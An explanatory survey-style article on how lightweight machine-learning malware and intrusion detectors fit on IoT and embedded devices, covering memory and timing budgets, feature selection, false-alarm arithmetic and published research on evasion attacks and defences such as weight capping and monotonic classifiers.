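# Security of lightweight machine-learning detectors on embedded and IoT devices

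## What a lightweight detector is and how it is attacked

Embedded devices are computers inside other products, such as routers, cameras, electricity meters and factory sensors. Those that communicate over a network make up the Internet of Things (IoT). Malware infects embedded devices as it does desktop computers. The best-known example, Mirai, took over hundreds of thousands of IoT devices and in 2016 used them to flood internet services with traffic from many machines at once. Buttyán and Ferenc describe this as the largest distributed denial-of-service attack on internet services. Ordinary antivirus products are of little use on embedded devices because many don't support the devices' operating systems and, as Buttyán and Ferenc point out, they often need gigabytes of storage and memory.

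A lightweight detector is a machine-learning classifier or anomaly detector that fits within the memory, time and energy limits of a small device. A classifier learns from labelled examples of malicious and benign inputs. An anomaly detector learns normal activity and flags departures from it. An attacker who wants to run malware on the device has reason to study either kind of detector and change the malware until it evades it.

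### From raw data to alarm

The device collects raw data, computes features from it, passes the features to a model, compares the model's score with a threshold, and acts on the result. The raw data may be a file, a stream of network packets, a record of processor activity or a physical signal. The survey *Feature-Oriented IoT Malware Analysis* (2025) cites detectors that use instruction codes, the processor's built-in performance counters, and the power a device draws. A feature is a number computed from such data, such as a packet count or the frequency of an instruction. The model's only input is the list of these numbers, called the feature vector.

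Ieropoulos, Anthi and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering IoT Security*, built a complete example on the ESP32, a cheap microcontroller with Wi-Fi. Their device measured temperature and humidity and sent the data to a server. The software reads header fields from each packet to or from the device, such as direction, protocol, sequence number, window size and length. The team left out network addresses and port numbers, which would have tied the model to one network, and timestamps, because the board's time counter resets every 50 days. A hard-coded rule first picks out malformed packets and abnormal packet rates, so the model doesn't have to run on them. The remaining packets go to a 26 KB neural network with nine inputs and four small hidden layers. If the model classifies the traffic as anomalous, the board lights an LED.

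This detector uses a fixed set of features, which the designers chose before deployment and the board computes the same way for every packet until the next update. It is also deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output.

Even a model this small uses a noticeable amount of power and processor time. The board drew 0.355 watts in normal operation, 0.630 with the rule running and 0.930 with both the rule and the model running. During a denial-of-service attack, the model at first used so much processor time that the sensor stopped sending its data, and the team had to move the model to the chip's second core. The neural network reached an F1 score of 96%, a figure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A decision tree, which classifies by a sequence of yes-or-no tests, reached 99% but took roughly ten times the space.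 These scores come from one device, 24 hours of traffic and attacks the researchers launched themselves, and Ieropoulos and colleagues call the work a feasibility study.

### Which devices can run which detectors

*Terminology for Constrained-Node Networks* (Bormann, 2026) sorts small devices into classes by memory. The document comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and was approved as an informational text (IESG, *Document Action*). The main division is between microcontrollers, which usually have their memory on the chip and cannot easily support a general-purpose operating system, and devices that can run Linux. The last column of the table below is a rough estimate based on the sizes of published detectors and is not from Bormann.

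| Class | Working memory | Program storage | Example | What could run there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | far below 10 KiB | far below 100 KiB | ATtiny chip | at most a few fixed rules |
| 1–2 | about 10–50 KiB | about 100–250 KiB | smaller STM32 chips | a small tree or network on a few sensor or packet values |
| 3–4 | about 100–1,000 KiB | about 500–2,000 KiB | larger STM32 chips | a traffic detector of tens of kilobytes |
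| 10 | mostly 32–128 MiB | 4–16 MiB | OpenWRT routers | file scanners, monitors of programs and traffic |
| 15 | 0.5–1 GiB | ample | Raspberry Pi | most standard machine-learning software |

Model size alone rarely rules out a detector. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) compares recent lightweight intrusion detectors that range from 4.7 to 39.9 KB, well under a commonly cited budget of 250 to 500 KB for machine learning on microcontrollers. However, that budget is more than some smaller boards can provide. The Arduino Uno R4 Minima, the example in *Boosted Trees on a Diet* (2025), has 32 KB of working memory and 256 KB of flash storage, and the model has to share both with the operating system, the sensor data and the device's main task. The largest detector in the comparison would not fit in that working memory and would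 have to stay in flash.

The type of device also determines what a detector can inspect. A simple microcontroller usually runs one fixed program and has no downloaded files to scan, so its detector watches traffic or sensor values. A Linux router or camera can receive and start new programs, as the devices infected by Mirai did, so it is worth scanning its files and monitoring its running programs.

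Papers in this literature use "resource-constrained" for very different machines, so readers should check the test hardware. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists a Raspberry Pi 5 with 8 GB of memory as an IoT device, alongside microcontroller boards with 340 KB to 1 MB. The Pi has at least 8,000 times as much memory as these boards, so a detector that runs comfortably on it may not run on them at all.

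### Detection rate, false alarms and the threshold

Two rates describe how well a detector works. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the probability that the detector raises an alarm when the input is malicious. The false-positive rate is the probability that it raises an alarm when the input is benign. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) writes them as Pr(A|I) and Pr(A|¬I), with A for an alarm and I for an intrusion. Raising the detector's threshold lowers both rates, so fewer benign inputs trigger an alarm but more malicious ones go undetected.

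Even a 1% false-positive rate can make most of a detector's alarms false. On a device that checks 1,000 benign files a day, it produces 10 false alarms a day. If one malicious file also arrives each day and the detector catches 95% of such files, it raises about 0.95 correct alarms a day, so only 9% of its alarms are correct. If a malicious file arrives once in a hundred days, which is more realistic for a single household device, only about one alarm in a thousand is correct. Stefan Axelsson applied this base-rate argument to intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) maintains that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate must be.

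Measurements from a real security operations centre fit the arithmetic. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which the centre's staff faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Of these, 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) recommends accepting false alarms and having human analysts review them, because missing an attack is worse. This is sensible for an organisation with analysts, but a home camera has none. If its detector blocks ten harmless files a day, the owner will think the camera is broken and switch the detector off. Designers therefore have good reason to set the threshold so that the detector rarely raises an alarm. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the same device would raise one false alarm in ten days.

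Raising the threshold lowers the detection rate and makes the attacker's task easier. Malware passes once its score drops below the threshold, so the attacker has to lower the score by less.

### Attackers and what they know

An evasion attack changes a malicious input so that it keeps its function but the detector classifies it as benign. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies such attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the features, the model and its parameters, and can calculate which changes most reduce the detector's maliciousness score. A black-box attacker sees only the detector's outputs. Sometimes these include a numerical score, which the attacker can use to check whether each change helped. A verdict of only "malicious" or "benign" reveals less information, but published methods can work with that too. NIST reports that recent black-box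 attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Many attackers have partial knowledge of the detector. Security researchers often assume that the attacker knows which features the detector computes but not the model that uses them. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an attack of this type by Han and colleagues, which shifts the timing of malicious packets and injects extra ones until the detector classifies the resulting features as benign.

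A black-box attacker can also build a surrogate model, a private copy of the detector trained on the original's answers. The attacker has full knowledge of this copy, so they can run a white-box attack on it and try the result on the real detector. An evasive input transfers if it succeeds against a model other than the one it was made for. Researchers used this method against security company Proofpoint's email filter, a case that NIST lists. NIST also cites work by Demontis and colleagues, who found that transfer depends mainly on how inherently vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is.

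An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in use and designs the attack around it. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences by working out a suitable attack for each. A defence should therefore be judged by its detection under attack, the share of malicious inputs it still catches after the attacker has modified them. This figure means little unless the attacker in the test was adaptive.

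Real attackers often use much simpler methods. In a study summarised by NIST, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 evasive ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without any mathematical optimisation. Neither the phishing detector nor the email filter ran on a small device, so these cases show that evasion happens, but not how often it happens to embedded detectors.

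### Changing numbers and changing programs

In much of the research on evasion, the attacker edits only the feature vector, but a real attacker needs a program that still runs or traffic that still does its damage. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this difference. In a simplified version for a binary detector, z is the real file or traffic, φ is the feature extraction, s is the model's score and τ is the threshold. The detector raises an alarm when s(φ(z)) ≥ τ.

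- A feature-space attack looks for a change δ to the numbers such that s(φ(z) + δ) < τ.
- A problem-space attack looks for a transformation T of the object itself such that s(φ(T(z))) < τ, and T(z) must still work.

Finding a feature vector that evades the detector does not give the attacker a file that produces it. Feature extraction discards information, so many different files share one feature vector. Many other vectors correspond to no possible file. The attacker also usually cannot trace the gradient of the score back through the feature extractor φ to find which bytes to change.

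A connection of ten packets totaling 600 bytes averages 60 bytes per packet. An attacker who edits only the feature values can raise the average to 120 and leave the packet count and total unchanged, but no real connection has those three values. Padding each packet to 120 bytes also doubles the total to 1,200, which may push the detector's score back up. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features.

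They also set out four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the change automatically. The object must keep its function, which in practice means passing a set of tests, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing. The change must survive ordinary processing, such as the removal of unused code. The object should also look plausible to a human inspector, though this matters little on a device that nobody inspects.

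Network studies vary in how strictly they apply these limits. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) lets its attacks alter all features freely and concedes that some of the resulting traffic records could not come from any real connection. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) allows changes to only 42 features, because an attacker controls what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim replies. Both studies edit feature values without sending packets. This can matter, since in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), evasive traffic lost some of its effect once the researchers saved it as an ordinary packet file and read it back in.

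Success rates from feature-space attacks therefore tend to overstate what an attacker can achieve, and they can also mislead the defender. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) retrained Android malware detectors on evasive examples, some on altered feature vectors and others on modified apps. The gap between the two reached 96%, and detectors trained on altered vectors were sometimes useless against the modified apps.

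The need to keep a program working does not make successful attacks rare or slow. On a dataset of 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted code into malware and evaded both DREBIN, a well-known detector, and a hardened version of it. Each evasive app took a few minutes on average to produce. These were phone apps, and the method would need adapting to router firmware or packet streams.

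### What is special about small devices

The operator of an online detector can log queries, limit them and block suspicious accounts. The maker of a camera with a built-in detector cannot do this, because an attacker can buy the same camera and test malware on it for weeks without anyone noticing. Sometimes the attacker can also read the firmware, including the model, out of the chip. Huckelberry and colleagues rate memory extraction at 4.6 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, partly because it requires physical access. This score understates the problem for a detector, because physical access to one camera can be enough to attack the others. If every unit carries the same deterministic detector, malware that passes on the purchased camera will pass on all the others with that software version.

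A successful evasion can also stay useful for a long time, because some devices get software updates slowly or not at all. Bormann grades devices by how their software can change, and those in the lowest grade must be replaced to get a new version. *Are Trees Really Green?* (Sanna, Soi and colleagues, 2025) names the difficulty of patching as one reason why IoT devices stay vulnerable. Detectors become less effective even when nobody is trying to evade them. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Models for IoT Malware Detection under Data Scarcity* (2026) tested four types of model on IoT traffic and found that performance declined over time as the malware became more diverse.

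Whether anything else would stop the malware depends on where the device is used. Ieropoulos and colleagues assume a home whose owner does not know how to set up a firewall and may never have changed the router's settings. The detector on the device may be the only one in such a home. In a factory or an office, a central system often monitors the whole network, and some devices reach the internet only through a gateway that could run a larger detector. An attacker who gets past the small detector in such a network must still get past the larger one.

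## How device limits lead to fixed features

A lightweight detector uses a device's resources to collect data, store what it needs to remember (its state), compute features, run the model and receive updates. Research often concentrates on the model, though in many detectors it is one of the smaller demands on the device. Because of the larger demands, small devices usually compute a short, fixed list of simple features.

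The time to reach one decision is roughly

T = T_collect + T_features + T_model

and the memory needed is roughly

M = M_code + M_model + N(h + 4k).

Here N is the number of connections or programs the detector tracks at once, k is the number of four-byte features it keeps for each, and h is the number of bytes that identify each one. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) defines the energy used by a run of the model as its running time multiplied by the average power.

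### Where the time goes

Many traffic detectors judge a whole connection, or flow, and spend most of their time waiting for packets. *CATO* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searched for feature sets that are both accurate and fast. In one task, recognising 28 types of IoT device from their traffic, a conventionally chosen set of ten features needed ten packets and gave an answer 7.9 seconds after the first one arrived. A different set needed only three packets, took 0.1 seconds and was slightly more accurate. The processor was idle for nearly all of this time. One of the most accurate configurations used about two microseconds of processor time per flow. These measurements were made on a server, but a processor a thousand times slower would still need only two milliseconds.

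Computing the features can also take far longer than running the model. In *A-THENA*, Panopoulos, Bartsioka and colleagues (2026) measured both on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, a small Linux board. CICFlowMeter, a standard research tool, took 664 milliseconds to compute 77 statistics from a flow of 30 packets. Seven classifiers then took between 0.84 and 25.2 milliseconds each, so computing the features took at least 96% of the processing time.

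Much of this delay probably comes from the tool, which needed 290 milliseconds even for a flow of one packet, where there is almost no arithmetic to do. Panopoulos and colleagues, who reported that figure, regard the delay as inherent in computing such features, but a purpose-written program that updates a few counters would be much faster. Their result is a good reason not to copy a research feature set onto a device unchanged.

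A hardware malware detector is limited by how many kinds of event the processor can count at once, which is only two to six on small embedded processors. In *Customized Machine Learning-Based Hardware-Assisted Malware Detection in Embedded Devices*, Sayadi, Mohammadi Makrani and colleagues (2018) read the event counters every 10 milliseconds, and their classifiers, built as dedicated circuits, needed between 10 nanoseconds and about one microsecond. To fit the counter limit, they reduced 16 candidate events to four: branch instructions, branch misses, cache references and memory stores. Running a program several times would capture more events, but a detector that watches live programs can't do that.

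The model matters more when the other steps need little computation or when the model suits the device poorly. *On-Device Interpretable Tsetlin Machine-Based Intrusion Detection for Secure IoMT* (2026) compares ten classifiers on a Raspberry Pi. A decision tree took 0.26 microseconds per decision, while a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each input with stored training examples, took 3,615 microseconds and needed 277 MB of storage.

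The ESP32 detector from the previous section classifies single packets, so it doesn't wait for a flow to develop. The hard-coded rule and the neural network each account for about half of the extra power it draws. Ieropoulos and colleagues calculate that the board would need a 5.6 amp-hour battery, about the size of a medium power bank, to run both continuously for a day.

### Where the memory goes

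An illustrative example shows how features can use more memory than the model. Take a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It has 10 trees with 255 nodes each, and each node takes 8 bytes:

10 × 255 × 8 = 20,400 bytes, or about 20 KB.

The detector tracks 1,000 flows at once and keeps 80 four-byte features for each:

1,000 × 80 × 4 = 320,000 bytes, or 320 KB.

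Cutting the features from 80 to 10 shrinks the flow table by 280 KB, to 40 KB, while deleting the whole forest would save only 20 KB. The forest can also stay in flash storage because it doesn't change between updates, but the flow table changes with every packet and has to be in working memory, which is usually scarcer.

The flow table outgrows the forest at 64 flows with 80 features, and at 511 flows with 10 features. A gateway that serves many devices will easily pass both numbers, but a temperature sensor that talks to one server never will, so its designer has less to gain from cutting features.

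The example is also simplified. Each flow needs roughly another 13 bytes for its addresses, ports and protocol under IPv4. Some features share storage, since the average packet size can be calculated from a packet count and a byte total. Others, such as an exact median, can require the detector to keep many past values.

Network switches show the same trade-off. *SpliDT* (Parvez, Zulfiqar and colleagues, 2025) reports that one switch chip can track 100,000 flows with four stored values each, but only 65,000 with six. The total number of stored values is nearly the same, so every extra feature reduces the number of flows the switch can monitor. These switches are far more powerful than an IoT device, but they also have a fixed amount of fast memory to divide among flows.

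Compressing a model may not reduce its working memory. When Panopoulos and colleagues converted their 40 KB neural network to 8-bit numbers, it ran 1.37 times as fast but used the same amount of memory. They attribute the unchanged memory use to the software that runs the network, which reserves a fixed amount however small the model is.

### How designers choose the features

Designers usually start with dozens of candidate features and reduce them with a statistical method. Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature X tells the designer about the label Y, here malicious or benign:

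I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ].

The sum runs over all combinations of feature value and label. A feature distributed identically in malicious and benign traffic scores zero. Scoring is fast, but it treats each feature separately, so two features that carry the same information can both rank highly. Recursive feature elimination deals with this by training a model on all the features, removing the least important one, retraining and repeating. It takes longer because it trains many models, but the training runs on the designer's computer and uses none of the device's resources.

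Mabulage and Athuraliya (2026), in *LiteShield*, combined the two methods. They used UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of normal and attack traffic from 2015, and cut its 45 features to 20. They trained six classifiers both to separate attacks from normal traffic and to name the type of attack.

| Classifier | Accuracy, attack or benign | Model size | Accuracy, type of attack | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
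| Nearest neighbours | 98.26% | 62.92 MB | 85.22% | 124.97 MB |
| Random forest | 98.01% | 1.91 MB | 80.39% | 4.32 MB |
| Decision tree | 96.91% | 0.64 MB | 78.47% | 2.29 MB |
| Logistic regression | 81.22% | 1.4 KB | 59.48% | 2.9 KB |
| Support vector machine | 80.44% | 1.3 KB | 59.53% | 2.7 KB |
| Naive Bayes | 69.50% | 1.8 KB | 43.26% | 4.3 KB |

Mabulage and Athuraliya recommend the random forest, which is almost as accurate as nearest neighbours at a thirtieth of the size. It would suit a Linux router, but even the 0.64 MB decision tree is too big for many microcontrollers. The models that would easily fit misclassify about one input in five or more. In this system, the choice of model affects the space needed more than the number of features does. Cutting 45 features to 20 saves 100 KB when the detector tracks 1,000 flows, while replacing the forest with the decision tree saves 1.27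 MB.

Mabulage and Athuraliya did not run LiteShield on IoT hardware or test it against any attacker, adaptive or not. They publish no false-positive rates. They also give no accuracy for the full set of 45 features, so the effect of feature selection on detection is unknown.

Ieropoulos and colleagues chose their features by hand from the data their board could capture. A standard ESP32 library gave them packet headers but not contents. They recorded 5.1 MB of traffic while a script launched flooding, oversized-packet, interception and sniffing attacks at random times. Because the model classifies each packet separately, it needs no flow table, but it can't detect attacks that are visible only across several packets. The packet-rate rule covers part of this gap. The scripted attacks included no evasion, so this system is also untested against an adaptive attacker.

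Neither mutual information nor recursive elimination takes into account how much computation a feature requires. In the device-recognition task of Wan and colleagues, recursive elimination produced the set that took 7.9 seconds. Adding up the computation for each feature separately doesn't solve the problem either, because two features taken from the same packet header share the work of reading it, so the second adds almost no computation.

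The only reliable method is to build and measure each combination of features, which soon becomes infeasible as the number of features grows. Wan and colleagues needed five days to measure every combination of six features and 50 packet limits, and they estimate that 25 features would take more than 7,000 years. Their search tool instead tests about 50 promising combinations. The standard methods for choosing features also ignore how easily an attacker can change each one, although a detector that uses few features can be easier to evade.

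### Why every input gets the same features

A detector could instead choose its features separately for each input, starting with one or two that are quick to compute and adding more only if the answer wasn't clear. *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with fixed feature sets on medical, marketing, image and synthetic data. A fixed set was among the best methods on three datasets, including those for diagnosing diabetes and predicting deaths in intensive care. On others, choosing features for each input was substantially more accurate. Fixed sets usually took less computation to train. None of the data came from security, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a malware or intrusion detector loses by fixing its features.

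A fixed feature set also makes running time predictable on a small device. Each tree in the example above can have seven levels of tests, so the forest needs at most 70 comparisons for any input. A detector that chooses features as it goes may be faster on average but slow on difficult inputs. An attacker can send many difficult inputs, so the designer has to reserve enough time for the slowest case. Fixed features make the load per packet easy to calculate, but they don't prevent overload, as the flood that silenced the ESP32 sensor shows.

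This predictability can reduce accuracy. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) proves that the best method with a limit on the average number of features per input makes smaller errors than the best method with the same limit on every input. An average limit lets the detector use fewer features on easy inputs and more on hard ones.

Certification is another reason to bound running time in some products. Safety standards such as IEC 61508 for industrial control systems and ISO 26262 for road vehicles require evidence that software meets its timing requirements. That evidence is easier to provide for a fixed sequence of operations, and repeatable outputs make tests easier to interpret. Most household devices don't go through this certification, and the papers on LiteShield and the ESP32 detector both justify their designs by accuracy and resource use.

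Integer arithmetic also favours simple features. Many microcontrollers have no hardware for fractional arithmetic and must do it in software, which is slow. Counts and byte totals are already integers. A tree can even test an average without dividing, because "the average packet exceeds 100 bytes" is the same test as "the total number of bytes exceeds 100 times the packet count". Logarithms, which features such as entropy need, are harder to avoid. The lack of such hardware also limits the choice of model. Ieropoulos and colleagues considered only basic neural networks and decision trees because their software library supported no other models on such simple boards.

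Designers have a reason to keep the same features for a long time, because changing them makes updates harder. For the example device, an update that changes only the model is about 20 KB. New features require new code to compute them, and usually new firmware, tests and training data. The device may also need room for both the old and new versions in case the update fails. Ieropoulos and colleagues warn that limited storage may restrict updates to the detector.

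Parvez and colleagues split a decision tree into smaller subtrees, each with its own features. This is a compromise between using one feature set for every input and choosing features freely for each. In a dataset with 41 candidate features, a subtree needed fewer than four on average. The tree runs on a network switch, which reuses the same memory for new features as a flow moves from one subtree to the next, so the whole tree can use up to five times as many features as earlier designs. However, each subtree uses data from only part of the flow, and the system relies on functions of network switches. Reusing memory this way should also work on a microcontroller, though Parvez and colleagues did not test it on one.

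### Why designers examine files without running them

A malware detector can use static analysis, which examines a file without running it, or dynamic analysis, which observes the program as it runs. Full dynamic analysis usually needs an isolated environment where malware can do no harm, and most small devices lack the resources for one. The program may also wait hours before doing anything malicious. A static detector can finish before the program starts, and its running time depends mainly on the size of the file. SIMBIoTA-ML, a malware scanner designed for IoT devices, is static partly for this reason.

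Sayadi and colleagues argue for dynamic analysis instead. Conventional static scanners look for known patterns in malicious files, called signatures, and constantly need new ones. The team considers these updates too demanding for devices with little computing power and bandwidth. Hardware counters greatly reduce the overhead of dynamic analysis because the processor counts the events anyway. This is a strong argument against signature lists but a weaker one against a static machine-learning model, which can recognise some new malware without an update. A detector that relies on counters also cannot raise an alarm until the program has started.

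### Learned features and newer hardware

A neural network can learn its own features from raw data, so the designer doesn't have to choose them. The usual objection on small devices is that this takes too much memory. A detector that uses counters can update them from each packet and then discard the packet, while a network that reads raw packets may have to store them first. Storing 64 bytes from each of 30 packets takes 1,920 bytes per flow, compared with 40 bytes for ten counters. These figures are again illustrative.

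Some papers recommend learned features without establishing whether a small device can run the models that learn them. *Lightweight Intrusion Detection System Using a Hybrid CNN and ConvNeXt-Tiny Model* (Roshanzadeh, Barati and Barati, 2025) reports 99.63% accuracy and presents automatic feature learning as an alternative to manual selection. The standard version of ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image-recognition network, has about 28 million parameters, or 28 MB at one byte each. The paper's dataset, N-BaIoT, supplies 115 precomputed traffic statistics. A device using the same inputs would have to compute these statistics itself before running the network.

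The system built by Panopoulos and colleagues is a stronger example. Their 40 KB network reads packet bytes and arrival times directly and takes 1.42 milliseconds for a 30-packet flow, with no separate figure for preparing the packets. Its accuracy on three IoT datasets was 100%, 100% and 93.8%, compared with 93.8%, 98.9% and 90.1% for a random forest, the best classifier using the 77 statistics. On the first two datasets, the network needed only the first packet of a flow, which greatly reduces waiting time and storage.

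The perfect scores are partly due to easy data. Panopoulos and colleagues note that the attacks in those two datasets have regular timing and differ clearly from benign traffic, and they acknowledge that they have not tested the system against attackers who manipulate timing. The test board runs Linux, and the detector used 3.25 MB of memory, more than most microcontrollers have. The Python software around the network may account for much of that, so a version written for a microcontroller could need far less.

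*CITADEL* (2026) detects radio jamming from measurements of the Wi-Fi channel. Its first stage is an 8-bit model, tested on an ESP32-C6, a cheap microcontroller with a single 160 MHz core. The model uses under 7 KB of flash and under 17 KB of working memory, and each decision takes 9.4 or 16.7 milliseconds, depending on the software that runs the model. At best, the chip makes about 106 decisions a second, which is enough for periodic channel measurements but too slow to check every packet in a flood of thousands per second.

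Some current microcontrollers can compute learned features, provided that the model is small and doesn't have to run too often. These features don't make the detector less predictable to an attacker. The *CITADEL* model gave exactly the same outputs on the chip as in a simulator on an ordinary computer, so an attacker who extracted the model could test inputs without the device.

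## Why a small feature set can be cheaper to evade

Designers of lightweight detectors use few features to save time and memory. This can also make evasion easier, because the attacker may have to change fewer features before malware passes as benign. How much easier depends on how the detector weights its features and which ones the attacker can change.

### Counting the changes an attacker needs

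The arithmetic is simplest for a linear detector. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm when the total, w·x, exceeds a threshold t. Suppose that all the weights are positive and that the attacker can lower each feature by at most c. Lowering feature i by c takes c·wᵢ off the score, so an attacker who wants to change as few features as possible starts with the largest weights. If w₍₁₎ is the largest weight, w₍₂₎ the next largest and so on, the attacker needs the smallest k for which

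c (w₍₁₎ + w₍₂₎ + … + w₍ₖ₎) ≥ w·x − t.

The right-hand side is the excess, the amount by which the malware's score is over the threshold. If the excess is 1.5 and c = 1, the attacker has to change two features to evade a detector with four features of weight 1, but 15 to evade one with forty features of weight 0.1. The weights add up to 4 in both detectors, but the second spreads that total over more features.

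Having many features doesn't make a detector harder to evade if a few of them have much larger weights than the rest. If one of the forty features had a weight of 2 and the other 39 shared the remaining 2, changing that feature alone would be enough to evade detection.

A small detector can also be impossible to evade. If the attacker can change only one of the four features, the score can fall by 1 at most, which is less than the excess of 1.5. Meanwhile, an attacker who controls any 15 of the forty equal features can still evade the larger detector. If A is the set of features the attacker can change, evasion is impossible when

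c Σ wᵢ < w·x − t, with the sum taken over the features in A.

What counts is therefore how much weight rests on features the attacker controls, such as the size and timing of the malware's own packets.

In real detectors, some features have negative weights because they are evidence that a file is benign, so the attacker raises them instead of lowering them. The number of changed features is also only a rough measure of effort, because of side-effect features. The formula is only a guide for decision trees and neural networks, which have no fixed weight for each feature.

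### Spreading the weight evenly

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, applied this reasoning to DREBIN, the linear Android detector. DREBIN records whether an app contains certain strings, such as a permission or the name of a system function. If the absolute weights add up to 1 and every feature lies between 0 and 1, the most that changing one feature can lower the score ranges from 1/d, when all d features have equal absolute weights, to 1, when a single feature has all the weight.

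Their training method sets upper and lower limits on each weight, and the designer can tighten them for features that are easier to manipulate. The team chose the limits by simulating attacks during training and balancing accuracy against detection under attack. They report only a slight drop in the detection rate when there is no attack.

This protection has limits. Pierazzi and colleagues evaded a detector of this type, the hardened version of DREBIN, although their attack needed more changes against it.

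Capping the weights adds no arithmetic on the device, but it works best with many features. Demontis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between security and sparsity, since a model with few features is compact but an attacker can evade it by changing only those few. A phone may be able to handle the extra features, but a traffic detector that tracks 1,000 connections would need another 120 KB of working memory to go from 10 four-byte features to 40.

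How evenly a detector spreads its weights is also a poor predictor of how hard it is to evade. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, trained 200 linear spam filters and compared the evenness of their weights with the average number of words an attacker had to change. The correlation was almost zero. They suggest that evenness fails as a measure because it does not take the data into account. The formula above is consistent with this. If most malware scores only just above the threshold, a few small changes are enough to evade the detector, however even its weights are.

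### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

Zhang and colleagues propose to measure the difficulty of evasion directly while selecting features. Their method looks for the feature set θ that maximises

G(θ) + λS(θ),

where G is the accuracy without an attack, S is the average minimum change needed to evade the detector, and λ sets the balance between them. Much like recursive feature elimination, the program adds or removes one feature at a time, but it also attacks the classifier trained on each candidate set and keeps the set with the best total.

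The method's first test was on spam, with a linear classifier and 500 candidate words. It did about as well as ordinary feature selection when there was no attack. Under attack, it caught significantly more spam at a 1% false-positive rate, whether it selected 100, 200, 300 or 400 words. But an attacker who knew the selected words and could change 20 of them in each email still evaded the filter almost every time, even with only a surrogate model trained on 500 emails.

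The second test used malicious PDF files, with the counts of 114 keywords as candidate features. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removal can break the file. Accuracy without an attack again stayed about the same. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, few of the method's improvements were statistically significant. Against an attacker with a surrogate, the method was significantly better for sets of 23, 46 and 68 features, except when the attacker could add no more than about three keywords.

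The method helped in the PDF test mainly because it selected keywords that are more common in malware than in legitimate files. An attacker who can only add keywords can't lower those counts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that designers could follow a simple rule of preferring features with low values in benign files, without simulating any attacks. Both the rule and the full method suit small devices because all the extra work happens before deployment.

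Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, disagree that small feature sets are less secure. Responding to an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' work, they argue that researchers should measure the attacker's change relative to the number of features. In the example above, the attacker changes half of the four features but 37.5% of the forty, so the smaller detector is harder to evade by this measure.

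One study tested linear classifiers on images of handwritten digits, ransomware and PDF malware. For the digits, evading the full model of 784 pixels took three times as much total change as evading a model of 10 pixels. Relative to the number of pixels, the smaller model needed four times as much. On the ransomware data, a model with 10 of the 232 features scored about 3.5 times higher on the study's measure of relative security but lost about 6% in accuracy. On the PDF data, accuracy fell by only 0.3%, but security also improved less, by about 70%.

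For most attacks on embedded devices, total change is probably the better measure of the attacker's effort. Inserting two function calls takes less work than inserting 15, whatever share of the features they represent. The relative measure is useful if the device also checks for unusual inputs, because Bao and colleagues found that evasive inputs differed more from normal ones when the model used fewer features. However, such a check takes memory, and an adaptive attacker would try to evade it too. Using few features can also make evasion harder when the attacker can shift each one only slightly. In the digit test, an attacker who spread the change over all the pixels had to shift them ten times as far to evade the 10-pixel model.

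### Detectors whose score cannot fall

Attackers often add harmless content to malware because removing code may break it. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a case in which Šrndić and Laskov inserted content into malicious PDFs and cut the PDFRATE detector's median score from nearly 100% to about 33%. The malicious content remained, but the added content outweighed it.

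A monotonic detector can prevent this because its score never falls when a feature rises. A linear detector is monotonic if it has no negative weights. The attacker must also be unable to lower any feature. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives a short proof that when both conditions hold, no change available to the attacker can turn an alarm into a benign verdict. Simple counts meet the second condition when the attacker can only add content. Proportions don't, because appending bytes of one value can lower the share of every other value in a file. Similarly, an attacker can lower the average packet size by sending extra small packets.

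The monotonic constraint usually makes detection worse because the detector can no longer use evidence that a file is benign. If a malicious program differs from a benign one only by lacking some of its features, a monotonic detector can't tell them apart. Incer and colleagues, cited by Herzog and colleagues, measured a drop of about 13% in the detection rate.

The guarantee also fails against an attacker who can delete content. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) compared monotonic classifiers with neural networks trained to withstand both insertions and deletions. The monotonic classifiers did best against insertions, but the networks were more robust when the attacker could make any kind of change.

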